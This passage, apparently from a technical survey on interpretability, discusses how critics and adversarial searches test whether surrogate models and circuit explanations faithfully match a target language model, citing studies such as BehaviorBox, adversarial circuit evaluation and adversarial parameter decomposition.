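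Critics that see only outputs can still be very accurate, because language models have recognizable styles. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 responses from each of five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each response. It was right on 97.1 percent of unseen responses, compared with 20 percent for guessing. But style is easy to copy. When they fine-tuned two base models from different companies on the same ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5 percent to 59.8 percent, even though the models still differed in their weights and earlier training. A low score from an outputs-only critic is therefore weak evidence that a surrogate gives the same answers as the target.

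Comparing pairs works for numerical predictions too. In *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests* (2015), Lloyd and Ghahramani kept each real input, drew an output from a model's prediction for it, and used the maximum mean discrepancy to compare these pairs with the real ones. On a series of solar measurements, three of their four models had p-values that round to zero. For one of the three, the mismatch was large in a stretch of years when the measurements varied unusually little, and comparing outputs alone could not have shown when it occurred.

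*Outcome Indistinguishability* starts by showing the critic pairs of an input and an outcome, then adds three more levels of access. In its example, a medical board audits a program that estimates patients' chances of surviving five years. At the first level, the board receives patient files, each with an outcome that is either real or drawn at random from the program's estimate, and tries to tell which. At the second, it also receives the program's estimate for each patient. At the third, it can query the program about any patient, and at the fourth, it can read the program's code.

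Showing the critic the surrogate's probabilities helps if it can't work them out from the input. Suppose the target answers "yes" with probability 0.6 on half of the inputs and 0.4 on the other half, the surrogate uses 0.8 and 0.2 instead, and the critic is too simple to learn which inputs belong to which half. If the critic sees only inputs and answers, it can only guess, because both systems answer "yes" half of the time. If each example also includes the surrogate's probability of "yes", the critic can label an example "target" whenever the answer is the one to which the surrogate gives the lower probability. That happens in 40 percent of the target's examples and 20 percent of the surrogate's, so the critic's advantage is 0.2.

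Giving the critic more access can also require a larger surrogate. *Outcome Indistinguishability* proves that, at the first two levels, a predictor can pass every test up to a given size and be larger than those tests by only a factor proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. At the top two levels, under plausible assumptions from complexity theory, no polynomial in the size of the tests and $1/\varepsilon$ bounds the size a predictor may need. A surrogate small enough to read may therefore be unable to pass the tests of a critic that can query it.

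### Activations, and what the explanation leaves out

On ordinary inputs, a critic that receives only inputs and outputs has an advantage of 0 against the $B$-only explanation of the two-route network. If the critic also receives the value of node $A$, which the explanation fixes at 0, it can label an example "target" whenever $A = 1$. Its advantage is then $p$, the share of inputs for which the bit is 1.

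Showing the critic activations works only if the surrogate has activations that correspond to the target's. A sparse autoencoder supplies them directly, a lookup table has none, and a distilled model usually needs a fitted mapping between its layers and the target's. Activations are also so precise that detection can be trivial. If an activation is always 0.7310 in the target and 0.7311 in the surrogate, the total variation distance is 1, although the outputs may be practically identical. Researchers therefore have to check whether a difference in activations affects the output.

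Liang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Infidelity Learning for Model Interpretation*, trained a critic on what an explanation omits. One of their examples is a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. A second network, the explainer, marks ten words in each review. A third learns to predict the classifier's verdict from those ten words, and a fourth, the adversary, learns to predict it from all the other words. The explainer's training minimizes

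$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{marked}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{unmarked}},$$

where the two terms are the prediction losses of the third network and the adversary. It therefore favors words that make the first prediction easy and the second one hard.

The ten words were nearly sufficient. Given only those words, the classifier reached the same verdict as on the full review 98.5 percent of the time. Twenty Tencent employees who saw only the marked words of 500 reviews matched the verdict 93.0 percent of the time. But the remaining words were informative too. A new network trained as a critic predicted the verdict from them with 81.8 percent accuracy, where guessing would give about 50 percent. The original classifier, given the same remaining words, matched its own verdict only 59.1 percent of the time. The critic's result makes the explanation look less complete, but it is probably more accurate, because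 the original classifier was never trained on reviews with missing words.

The 81.8 percent does not show that the classifier used the unmarked words, because reviewers repeat themselves and words that the classifier ignored can still reveal its verdict. An adversary can also miss inputs that the model used. In the earlier example of a model that checks whether an odd number of coin flips are heads, every flip is essential, but an adversary that receives only the omitted flip can do no better than guess. A safer test would measure how much better a predictor does when it receives the whole input than when it receives only the marked words.

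Removing words can also create a signal. Liang and colleagues describe an explainer that hides the first half of every positive review and the second half of every negative one. A network could then predict the verdict from the position of the gap alone, which they call a combinatorial shortcut. Something similar seems to have happened when they trained their own explainer without the adversary. A newly trained network predicted the verdict from the ten marked words 99.3 percent of the time, while the original classifier, which had no chance to learn such a shortcut, did so 78.3 percent of the time.

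### Differences that do not matter to the user

A critic's score includes differences that no user cares about, and these can hide the ones that matter. Suppose the target uses bold type in 70 percent of its answers, whatever the question, and the surrogate never does. This alone can give the critic an advantage of 0.7. If the surrogate also answers 10 percent of the questions wrongly, the best possible advantage is still 0.7, because the best rule labels answers with bold type "target" and all others "surrogate", and so already attributes the wrong answers to the surrogate.

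Sun and colleagues measured how much such differences contribute by training their classifier on altered versions of the five chat models' responses.

| What the classifier receives | Accuracy (guessing: 20%) |
|---|---|
| Full response | 97.1% |
| Response without punctuation and formatting | 95.1% |
| The same, with the words in random order | 88.9% |
| The same, with the letters in random order | 39.1% |
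| Formatting only, with a placeholder for the text | 73.1% |
| Paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

Formatting alone gave 73.1 percent accuracy, but removing it made little difference because word choice was also distinctive. For example, Claude used "the" and "and" much less often than the other models. Asking for plain text in the prompt also had a small effect, lowering accuracy on four open models from 96.3 percent to 91.4 percent.

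One remedy is to choose a noise floor that includes the irrelevant differences. When Sun and colleagues ran a single Llama model with four decoding methods (rules for choosing the next token from the model's probabilities), their classifier distinguished pairs of methods with an accuracy of 50.0 to 59.6 percent, an advantage of up to 0.19. The advantage between the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 was 0.26. Researchers who don't care about decoding could use the advantage between two decoding methods as the floor. If they do care, they should run the target and the surrogate with the same method.

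A floor is reliable only when the irrelevant differences are small. In the bold-type example, researchers might measure the floor by comparing the target with a copy that never uses bold type, which gives 0.7. The surrogate's advantage is also 0.7, so its normalized score is a perfect 1, even though a tenth of its answers are wrong.

It would be better to strip the bold type from both systems' answers before the critic sees them. This reduces the best possible advantage to 0.1, all of it from wrong answers. Applying the same fixed editing rule to both systems cannot raise the best possible advantage, so any difference the critic still detects was there before the edit. But the edit may also remove something important, as when a summary leaves out the one detail that the surrogate got wrong.

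Researchers could also limit the completeness claim to settings where irrelevant differences rarely arise, such as multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers.

Choosing a floor is harder when it is unclear how much variation is normal. For models of the brain, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) argue in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* that a model should match both behavior and internal activity, but only as closely as one brain matches another. Researchers choose a measure of distance between recorded responses, with a correction for measurement noise. They then calculate the distances between pairs of animals and between the model and each animal. The model passes if a two-sample test finds no difference between these two sets of distances and the model's distances are not systematically larger.

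By this standard, some models are closer to the goal than they seemed. Feather and colleagues report that models reach about 90 percent of the consistency between animals in macaque inferior temporal cortex, which is involved in recognizing objects, but are still far below it in dorsomedial frontal cortex. The standard is too lenient in small studies, because a model passes when the test fails to find a difference. With three animals and a symmetric distance, there are only three distances between animals and three between the model and the animals, so a two-sided rank-sum test cannot give a p-value below 0.1.

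For a language model, the counterpart of a second brain is a second model with the same training but different random starting weights. This would probably give a much more lenient floor than a rerun of the same model. It suits a claim about what a kind of training generally produces. An explanation of one particular model should use the rerun, because it must also explain the features that distinguish that model from others trained the same way.

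### From a score to a list of faults

The critic's outputs on individual examples can help show what the surrogate gets wrong, which a score cannot. If $d$ is the best critic's output for an example, $d/(1-d)$ is the target's probability of producing that example divided by the surrogate's. An output of 0.9 means the target is nine times as likely as the surrogate to produce it. If researchers sort the test examples by this ratio, one end of the list shows what the target does but the surrogate rarely does, and the other end shows the reverse. The sizes of the ratios are meaningful only if the critic is well calibrated.

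A simpler critic may be easier to interpret. Sun and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the frequencies of words and word pairs. Its accuracy on the five chat models was 85.5 percent, lower than the neural network's, but its coefficients show which phrases it relies on. These phrases include "certainly" and "such as" for ChatGPT, and "according to" and "based on" for Claude.

The kernel test has its own version of this ranking, called the witness function:

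$$f(z) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim P}[k(z,w)] - \mathbb{E}_{w \sim Q}[k(z,w)].$$

The witness function is the average similarity of an example $z$ to the target's examples minus its average similarity to the surrogate's. It is positive where the target's examples are more concentrated and negative where the surrogate's are. Lloyd and Ghahramani used it to find faults in networks that generate handwritten digits. They trained 1,500 copies of one network, drew one image from each, and looked at the images that the networks produced too often. These included a 0 where the network should have drawn a 7, and a 5 where it should have drawn an 8.

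The usual smooth kernels can miss isolated failures. In another example, Lloyd and Ghahramani fitted a bell curve to 66 historical measurements of the speed of light, deliberately ignoring two outliers. The curve fit the outliers very badly, but the test gave a p-value of about 0.5. A surrogate that fails on a few unusual prompts could go unnoticed in the same way.

*Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) applied the witness function to explanations. Its method, MMD-critic, explains a dataset with a small set of typical examples, called prototypes, and adds "criticisms", which are examples that the prototypes represent badly. To find criticisms, it selects data points where the witness function between the dataset and the prototypes is largest in absolute value. An extra term rewards variety so that the criticisms don't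 all show the same fault. For photographs of dogs, the criticisms included dogs in costumes.

Jitkrittum (2017), in slides that share the paper's title, reports the results of a pilot study in which people sorted animal photographs into groups. They were right 87.5 percent of the time when shown prototypes and criticisms, 75 percent with prototypes alone and 55 percent with randomly chosen examples. As Jitkrittum points out, only three or four people took part, so the gap between the first two figures could easily be due to chance.

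Local two-sample tests look for regions where two distributions differ by more than chance. *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* (2018) turns the comparison into a regression problem. In astronomy, *Local Two-Sample Testing* (2017) trains a random forest on one part of a galaxy dataset and calculates p-values on the rest. The method also identifies which measurements do most to distinguish the two populations. The same split matters for surrogates, because a search through thousands of prompts will find some large differences by chance.

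The region can be as small as a single input. Linhart, Gramfort and Rodrigues (2023), in *L-C2ST*, train one critic on input-output pairs from the whole scope. To examine a particular input $x_0$, they draw outputs $y$ from the approximation they are checking and average

$$\left(d(y, x_0) - \tfrac12\right)^2.$$

A value near zero means the critic can't distinguish the approximation from the truth at that input. For a surrogate, the same procedure would show which prompts the surrogate handles badly, without running the target again. In a simulation of brain signals, a standard check that tested each parameter separately found no fault in an approximation, but the local test found errors that grew toward both ends of one parameter's range. The result still depends on the critic. On a harder benchmark, as the approximation improved, the local statistic fell much faster than that of a critic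 with access to the true distribution at each input, so it probably understated the remaining error.

### Naming the differences with BehaviorBox

Someone still has to work out what the examples in a list have in common. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) automates much of this for two language models. It runs both models on the same existing text and records the probability each gives to every word. It then represents each word by these two probabilities and 768 numbers from a separate network, which encode the word's meaning and context. It scales up the probabilities to make up 70 percent of the total magnitude, because the other 768 numbers would otherwise outweigh them.

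A sparse autoencoder with 3,000 features then learns to rebuild these numbers from about 50 active features per word. For each feature, the method collects up to 50 words that activate it most strongly. It keeps the feature only if the median difference between the models on those words exceeds 0.1 in probability or 1 in log-probability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then checks whether the words form a coherent group, describes the group and reviews the description in a second round. Tjuatja and Neubig corrected or discarded the descriptions that were still wrong.

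One study compared Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models on about 80 million words of web pages, books, code and academic papers. The 13-billion-parameter models were better than the 7-billion ones at predicting nonstandard spelling and dialect. The chat version of the smaller Llama model predicted the text much worse overall than its base version, with a perplexity of 13.9 per word compared with 9.9 (lower is better). Yet the chat version did better on 17 of the 26 features that distinguished the two, many of them involving narrative style or common phrases. Llama and OLMo models of the same size differed by less than 0.1 in perplexity, but this comparison produced the most distinguishing features. An average loss could similarly hide differences between a target and its surrogate.

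These results come from text that neither model wrote, so Tjuatja and Neubig also checked whether the differences appear when the models write freely. They picked eight strings from the features that distinguish the 13-billion-parameter Llama and OLMo models, and counted them in 500 texts from each model. The frequencies of six strings differed significantly in the predicted direction. A seventh, the "morrow" of "to-morrow", did not occur in these texts, but in 5,000 further texts Llama produced it 20 times and OLMo never did.

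If a target and a surrogate both give probabilities for words, BehaviorBox could also compare them to list what an explanation misses. However, many of the features it finds concern tabs, commas and quotation marks, which a user may not care about. The method also discards any feature active on fewer than ten words, so it can miss rare failures. Tjuatja and Neubig do not measure how much of the total difference between two models their features cover. Researchers could measure this by training a critic once on full examples and once on the named features alone. If the two advantages are close, the features cover most of what that critic can detect.

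## Critics that choose the inputs or the interventions

The critics described so far are passive. They judge examples drawn from a distribution of inputs that researchers fix, so their scores estimate how much the surrogate differs from the target on average. An active critic chooses the inputs itself, or chooses interventions, such as which parts of the network to remove, and its score measures the largest difference it finds.

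### From an average to a worst case

Write $P_x$ and $Q_x$ for the distributions of the target's and the surrogate's outputs on a single input $x$. Both systems receive inputs from the same distribution $\mu$, so the total variation distance between their examples is the average of the distances on single inputs:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\big[\mathrm{TV}(P_x,Q_x)\big].$$

No passive critic can have a larger advantage than this. An active critic can submit the same input repeatedly, so its limit is the largest value of $\mathrm{TV}(P_x,Q_x)$ over inputs in the scope.

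Choosing the inputs helps a critic greatly with the surrogate that is wrong on 1 percent of inputs. On those inputs the target usually answers "B" and the surrogate "A", but the best passive critic is right only 50.4 percent of the time overall. A critic that picks one of those inputs and labels every "B" as the target's is right 90 percent of the time, which raises its advantage from 0.008 to 0.8. If it collects eight answers and reports a difference when at least seven of its labels are correct, it has a false-alarm rate of 3.5 percent and a power of 81 percent. The passive accuracy test needed about 97,000 examples for similar power.

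The count of eight answers leaves out the search for an odd input. A random sample of 299 inputs has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one. If both systems report their probabilities, the critic can recognize an odd input immediately. If they return only sampled answers, the largest estimated difference may be due to chance, as in a local two-sample test. Suppose two identical systems answer "A" or "B" with equal probability, and a critic compares ten answers from each on 1,000 inputs. The largest gap in the share of "A" answers will usually be 0.7 or more, so here too the critic should measure its advantage on fresh answers.

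Some failures are much harder to find. Suppose the inputs are 40-bit strings, and the target and the surrogate agree on all of them except one, where the target follows a special rule. The average advantage is about one in a trillion, and the worst-case advantage is 1. There are $2^{40}$ strings, about 1.1 trillion, so a random search that never repeats a string needs about half a trillion tries on average. That takes about six days at a million tries per second and 17 years at a thousand. Strings that differ from the exception by a single bit produce no unusual output, so near misses don't help the search.

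Access to activations might help a critic find the string. If one activation happened to count how many of the 40 bits match, the critic could start from any string, flip one bit at a time and keep the flips that raise the count. This would take at most 41 runs. But a network doesn't have to contain such an activation.

An active search gives a lower bound on the worst case. Anyone can check a bad input that the critic finds by running both systems on it, but the search does not show whether a worse one exists.

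### A greedy search for damaging removals

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes an early active search for interventions. The paper examines how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. It identifies a circuit of 26 attention heads, the units that make up each attention layer.

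They measured performance as the model's score for the right name minus its score for the repeated name, before the model converts scores into probabilities. This difference averaged 3.56 in the full model and changed by 0.46 when they removed every head outside the circuit, so the circuit kept 87 percent of the performance.

Three heads, called name movers, seemed mainly responsible for copying the right name to the output. But removing all three lowered the difference by only 5 percent, because other heads took over their role. An explanation could therefore match the model well and still miss some of its components, as in the two-route network where either node is enough.

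To detect this, the team compared the circuit with the model while removing the same heads from both. If $F$ is the average score difference, $M$ the model and $C$ the circuit, then

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small for every set $K$ of heads in the circuit. With 26 heads there are about 67 million such sets, too many to test. The team tried random sets, then whole groups of heads with the same role, and finally a greedy search. At each step, the greedy search drew ten of the remaining heads at random and removed the one that changed the circuit's own performance most. This is a crude method, since a head can matter a great deal to the circuit without widening the gap between the circuit and the model.

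Random sets and whole groups produced only small gaps, which suggested that the circuit was complete. The greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87 percent of the model's original score difference. The sets it found were hard to interpret. For example, one combined two name movers with three earlier heads that have different functions.

Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and several others. On ordinary inputs, its gap from the model was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. Removing random sets or whole groups showed that it was less complete. However, the greedy search, which was the strongest, found similarly large gaps for both circuits and so could not rank them.

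### The worst inputs for three published circuits

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for inputs on which circuits fail. They tested the indirect-object circuit and two others. The greater-than circuit, also in GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. The docstring circuit, in a four-layer model with attention but no MLPs, predicts which argument a Python function's documentation will describe next.

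They ran each circuit by resampling ablation, which replaces activations outside the circuit with those from a second prompt. They drew 1,000 ordinary prompts and 1,000 second prompts, tried all million pairs, and measured the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and the circuit's. They repeated the test with a million pairs matched as in the original datasets. In the indirect-object task, for example, matched prompts mention the same place and object and differ only in the names.

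| Circuit | Mean KL, any pair | Maximum KL, any pair | Mean KL, matched pairs | Maximum KL, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |

With matched pairs, the indirect-object circuit does fairly well on average, but its worst case is 15 times its mean. The failures occur on harmless sentences. Given "Then, Erica and Justin went to the house. Justin gave a kiss to", the model predicts "Erica", but with some second prompts the circuit predicts "them". The circuit does especially badly on "kiss" and "necklace", so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts outside the circuit become active when a romantic object is involved. The pattern is not clean, though. The dataset has only eight objects, and "basketball" is the object in the ordinary prompt of four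 of the ten worst pairs, including the worst.

The greater-than circuit did much better, making the same top prediction as the model even in its ten worst cases. A worst-case result can also depend more on the replacement activations than on the circuit, as with the docstring circuit, where seven of the ten worst pairs share the same second prompt.

It is debatable whether the unmatched pairs are a fair test. The researchers who found the circuits tested them on matched pairs, so a prompt about a different place and object goes beyond those tests. The argument for allowing any pair is that the published explanation of the indirect-object circuit never mentions places or objects, so changing them should make no difference. That seems right as a test of the explanation, but it is a broader claim than the circuit originally had to meet. Allowing any pair, with no other change, raises the mean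 from 0.59 to 5.15.

This search was not very active. It drew pairs at random and kept the worst, so its maximum depends heavily on the number of draws. For the indirect-object circuit with any pair allowed, one pair in 10,000 had a divergence above 12.25, so the maximum from 10,000 draws would typically have been near 12.25 instead of 14.64.

A high percentile is easier to estimate than a maximum. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove that if $n$ independent draws are sorted from smallest to largest, the value at position $k$ is at least the true $p$-th percentile with probability

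$$\Pr\big(\mathrm{Binomial}(n,p) \le k-1\big).$$

With 1,049 draws, the sample's 99.5th percentile exceeds the true 99th percentile with 95 percent confidence. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9 percent confidence and a similarly small margin takes about 31,000 draws. But such a bound does not cover anything beyond the percentile, so it cannot detect a rule that fires on one string in a trillion.

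### How adversarial parameter decomposition works

Adversarial parameter decomposition, which Bushnaq and colleagues published in 2026, is the most developed use of an active critic on an explanation of a language model. The critic is an adversary that searches over interventions during training. Four of the paper's eight authors work at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

As motivation, Goodfire's *Paper Summary* gives the example of a model whose weights encode that Paris is the capital of France. Many prompts do not need this fact. On those prompts, the output should be the same whether the part of the weights that stores it is removed or left in.

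The method begins by splitting each weight matrix $W$ into rank-one parts. Each part is the product of two vectors, so it reads one direction in the incoming activations and writes one direction in the outgoing ones. The parts and a small leftover matrix $\Delta$ add up exactly to the original weights:

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta.$$

A second network, trained together with the parts, takes the target's activations as input and gives each part an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at each position in the text. An importance of 0 is a claim that the part can be fully or partly removed without affecting the output at that position. The leftover matrix always has an importance of 0.

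Training then tests these claims. It multiplies each part by

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1,$$

runs the model with the altered weights, and measures the KL divergence from the original output. A part with importance 1 always stays at full strength. A part with importance 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1, depending on $r_c$. Half of the test uses random values of $r_c$. For the other half, an adversary adjusts the values step by step in whatever direction increases the divergence. The remaining terms in the training loss favor few important parts, discourage parts that are important too often, and keep the leftover matrix small.

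The adversary matters because errors can cancel. Suppose one part adds 3 to the score of a word and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that removes all "unimportant" parts together would accept both as unimportant. Removing only one shifts the score by 3, and an adversary would quickly find this. Removing parts at random would also reveal it, but the average shift would be only 1.

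Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, splitting 24 matrices into 38,912 parts. About 10,000 of these parts ended up in use, and 205 were important at a typical position.

### Results with and without an attack

The target model's log loss in predicting the next token of new text was 2.71. With random removal, the loss was 2.84, which the target had reached after about 27 percent of its training. Keeping only the parts with an importance above zero gave 2.94. The model does better when random fractions of the parts marked as unimportant remain, so those parts contribute a little.

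The results were much worse under attack. This test used 128 passages of 512 tokens, and the adversary had to find one set of values $r_c$ for all of them.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the target |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A KL divergence of 0.83 nats limits a critic's advantage on a single next token to 0.75, by the inequality between total variation and KL divergence. A model that guessed uniformly among the 50,277 possible tokens would have a divergence of at most $\ln 50{,}277$, about 10.8. After 160 steps, the altered model's divergence is above that bound, so the model is confidently wrong and worse than a uniform guess. The divergence was still rising when the search ended.

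In a small case study, such an attack exposed a failure that a search without an adversary had missed. On the prompt "The princess lost her crown", the target gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The researchers first searched without an adversary for the smallest set of parts that still predicted this word, and found six parts in two readable pathways. One pathway carries gender information forward from "princess", and the other responds to the verb by favoring a pronoun. Alone, the six parts give "her" a probability of 0.895. Four steps of adversarial search over the supposedly unimportant parts reduced that probability to below 0.0005.

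When the researchers included the adversary in the search for parts, the set grew from six parts to 150, and the same attack lowered the probability only to 0.443. The six parts are enough to produce the word, but they leave out the parts that hold back other words. The researchers expect the same problem in much of the published work that finds subnetworks by removing parts without an adversary.

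Even a passive critic could have detected a difference here. On this prompt, the target predicts "her" with probability 0.586 and the six-part version with probability 0.895, so a critic that attributes "her" to the surrogate has an advantage of about 0.31. The 150 parts running alone predict "her" with probability 1.000, which gives an advantage of 0.41. The larger set is more robust to attack, but its unattacked output is further from the target's because the search rewarded a high probability for "her" instead of a match to the target's 0.586. A method can improve either robustness or behavioral completeness while making the other worse.

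### The case for robustness, and for stopping short of total robustness

Bushnaq and colleagues want robustness because they hope to combine explanations of single prompts into an explanation of the whole model. To show what can go wrong without it, they describe a fake decomposition. It has a made-up component for each training text, which reproduces the model's output on that text and is marked as important there and nowhere else. Running only the important component matches the model's output perfectly on every training text, but the decomposition is a lookup table that has nothing to do with how the model works.

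Requiring robustness rules out the lookup table. Suppose the set of parts $S_1$ explains one prompt and $S_2$ explains another. For the explanations to combine, a model containing both sets should still give the right output on both prompts. The lookup table's components would interfere with each other and fail. This example supports testing many combinations, but it does not show that an adversary is necessary, since random removal would almost certainly break the lookup table too. Better evidence for the adversary is the researchers' finding that training without one produces decompositions that pass the random test but do worse than chance under attack.

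However, they do not want total robustness. Networks probably contain many circuits that are idle on any given input but still add a little noise. Suppose 400 idle circuits each add or subtract 0.05 from a score, half in each direction, for a total of zero. Removing a random half of them typically shifts the score by about 0.5. An adversary that removes exactly the 200 negative ones shifts it by 10, without finding anything that the model uses on this input. A method that had to resist such attacks would have to classify all 400 circuits as important.

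The proposed remedy is to make the adversary use the same removals on many inputs. If the signs of the noise vary independently between inputs, removals tuned to one input have little effect on the others. In the example with 400 circuits, the best single set of removals for 128 inputs can raise the score by only about 0.7 on average, compared with 10 for one input. A missing mechanism that matters on all 128 inputs would still have its full effect on the score.

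How much robustness is enough remains an open question. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a decomposition is robust enough if it survives the combinations of removals that people will actually make when they study or edit the model. For example, someone who wants to delete a model's knowledge of biology needs to know that removing the parts that hold it won't affect other topics. The researchers also say that their decomposition is less robust than they would like and that substantially more robustness is probably achievable.

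### Real faults and artificial ones

An active critic's clearest evidence is a prompt within the scope on which the target and the surrogate give different answers when both run normally. The surrogate is wrong about that prompt, however the critic found it. Interventions are harder to interpret because they can put the network in a state that no input would produce.

An unnatural state can still be informative. In the two-route network, nodes $A$ and $B$ always have the same value on real inputs, so the network never enters a state where $A$ is 1 and $B$ is 0, but forcing it into that state can show a researcher that it has two routes. The backup heads in GPT-2 are a less clear case, since they take over fully only after someone removes the name movers. Wang and colleagues suspect that the cause is dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, so similar damage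 may well have occurred during training. An explanation of the model's behavior on ordinary prompts can omit this takeover with little loss of accuracy, but an explanation meant to predict the effect of removing heads must include it.

So whether the attack works repeatedly matters more than whether the state is natural. Researchers can test this by applying the removals found on one set of prompts to new prompts. If the damage persists, it points to a systematic fault; otherwise, the removals were probably tuned to noise in the first set.

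By this standard, the divergence of 40.2 is probably more than noise, because a single set of values had to work on 128 passages at once. It refutes the strict claim that any combination of "unimportant" parts can be removed. But the attack can also set thousands of parts to arbitrary strengths, and the researchers note that treating every rank-one part separately is stricter than necessary when several parts form one mechanism. The divergence is therefore a poor measure of how much the explanation of an ordinary prompt leaves out. Running the same attack on a correct decomposition of a toy model with known mechanisms would provide a useful baseline, since any damage it did there should be discounted.

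Another option is to restrict the attack to activations that the target itself produces. Bushnaq and colleagues ran a similar test on transcoders trained to replace all four MLP layers of the same model while preserving its final output. In one version of the training, each transcoder received activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. Tested under the same conditions, the best of these raised the loss by 0.32. When the transcoders received the target's own activations instead, the loss rose by 1.6 to 2.2. The target produces those activations on ordinary text, so an unnatural state cannot explain this failure. The transcoders had learned to compensate for each other's errors. The parameter decomposition raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 under both conditions, although transcoders did better when training and test conditions matched.

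The same restriction could apply to removals. For a given prompt, the adversary could add back only sets of parts that are important on other prompts. Bushnaq and colleagues propose focusing their adversary on such sets in future work. A successful attack of this kind would directly show that two explanations do not combine, the failure the researchers most want to avoid.

### Reporting the search budget

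The same decomposition has a worst-case divergence of 0.83 or 40.2 depending on how long the adversary searches, so a worst-case score means little without its search budget. That budget includes the size of the steps as well as their number. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend smaller steps when there are more of them, so that the adversary can tune its choices more finely. Researchers should also report how many times the search restarted, which inputs and interventions it could use, and whether one intervention had to work on many inputs.

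The scores of two surrogates can be compared only if the searches that produced them were comparable. Using the same settings for both searches may not be enough if the surrogates differ in size. Wang and colleagues drew ten heads per step for the full circuit but five for the smaller one, to make the two searches about equally random.

An evaluation should report the average score alongside the worst case. A surrogate that fails completely on one input gives the critic the same worst-case advantage as a null surrogate that fails on every input, and only the average distinguishes the two.

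Reporting the damage at several budgets is also more informative than reporting it at one. A steep rise, like the one between 80 and 160 steps, is a strong sign that the search has not yet reached the worst case. A flat curve is weaker evidence that it has. For the rule that fires on one 40-bit string, the curve would typically stay at zero for hundreds of billions of tries and then jump to the maximum.

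## What it means when the critic finds nothing

When a critic trained on many examples still has an advantage close to zero, we can conclude that the explanation is complete, or even that it describes how the target model works, only if four premises hold.

1. The critic's true advantage is close to zero, and not only the advantage measured on its test examples.
2. No other critic would do much better.
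3. If no critic can tell two systems apart, they behave alike within the scope.
4. If two systems behave alike, they work in the same way.

A large enough test set is enough to justify premise 1. Premise 3 follows from the mathematics because the critic's best possible advantage equals the total variation distance, although this is an average and can hide a rare failure. Premises 2 and 4 are much harder to defend. Any claim of completeness needs premise 2, while only a claim about mechanism needs premise 4.

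### A surrogate can always pass a limited critic

*Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution* (Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, 2009) proved a result that later authors call the complexity-theoretic regularity lemma. It implies that for any target and any fixed class of critics, there is a fairly simple surrogate that no critic in the class can distinguish from the target.

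Suppose the target answers each input $x$ with "yes" or "no". Let $g(x)$ be its probability of "yes" and $h(x)$ the surrogate's. A critic that sees the input and the answer amounts to a test $f$. Set $f(x) = 1$ if the critic attributes "yes" to the target and "no" to the surrogate, $f(x) = -1$ if it does the reverse, and $f(x) = 0$ if it gives both answers the same label. Its advantage is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\,(g(x) - h(x))\big].$$

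For any function $g$, any class of tests and any tolerance $\varepsilon$, the lemma guarantees a surrogate $h$ that no test in the class can distinguish from $g$ with advantage above $\varepsilon$. The surrogate is built from at most $1/\varepsilon^2$ tests in the class, however complicated $g$ is.

The proof is a loop.

1. Start with $h(x) = 0$ for every input.
2. Look for a test $f$ in the class, or the negative of one, whose advantage is still above $\varepsilon$.
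3. If there is one, replace $h$ with $h + \varepsilon f$ and go back to step 2.
4. If there is none, stop.

Each round lowers the mean squared error of $h$ by more than $\varepsilon^2$:

$$\mathbb{E}[(g-h)^2] - \mathbb{E}[(g-h-\varepsilon f)^2] = 2\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[f(g-h)] - \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}[f^2] > 2\varepsilon^2 - \varepsilon^2 = \varepsilon^2.$$

The error starts at 1 or less and cannot fall below 0, so the loop ends within $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, that is at most 400 rounds. If a round pushes $h(x)$ outside the range from 0 to 1, clipping it back brings it closer to $g(x)$.

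Suppose, for example, that a spam filter marks a message as spam with probability 0.9 if it contains both "free" and "prize", and with probability 0.3 otherwise. Each word appears in half of the messages, independently of the other. A critic can check for only one of the two words. The surrogate starts by giving every message the filter's overall spam rate, 0.45. A critic that checks for "free" then has an advantage of 0.15, because the filter marks 60 percent of messages with the word as spam and 30 percent of those without it. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the loop adds two patches that each raise the surrogate's probability by 0.05 if "free" is present and lower it by 0.05 if it is absent, then two similar patches for "prize".

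| Words in the message | Filter's probability of "spam" | Surrogate's, after four patches |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| One | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Neither | 0.30 | 0.25 |

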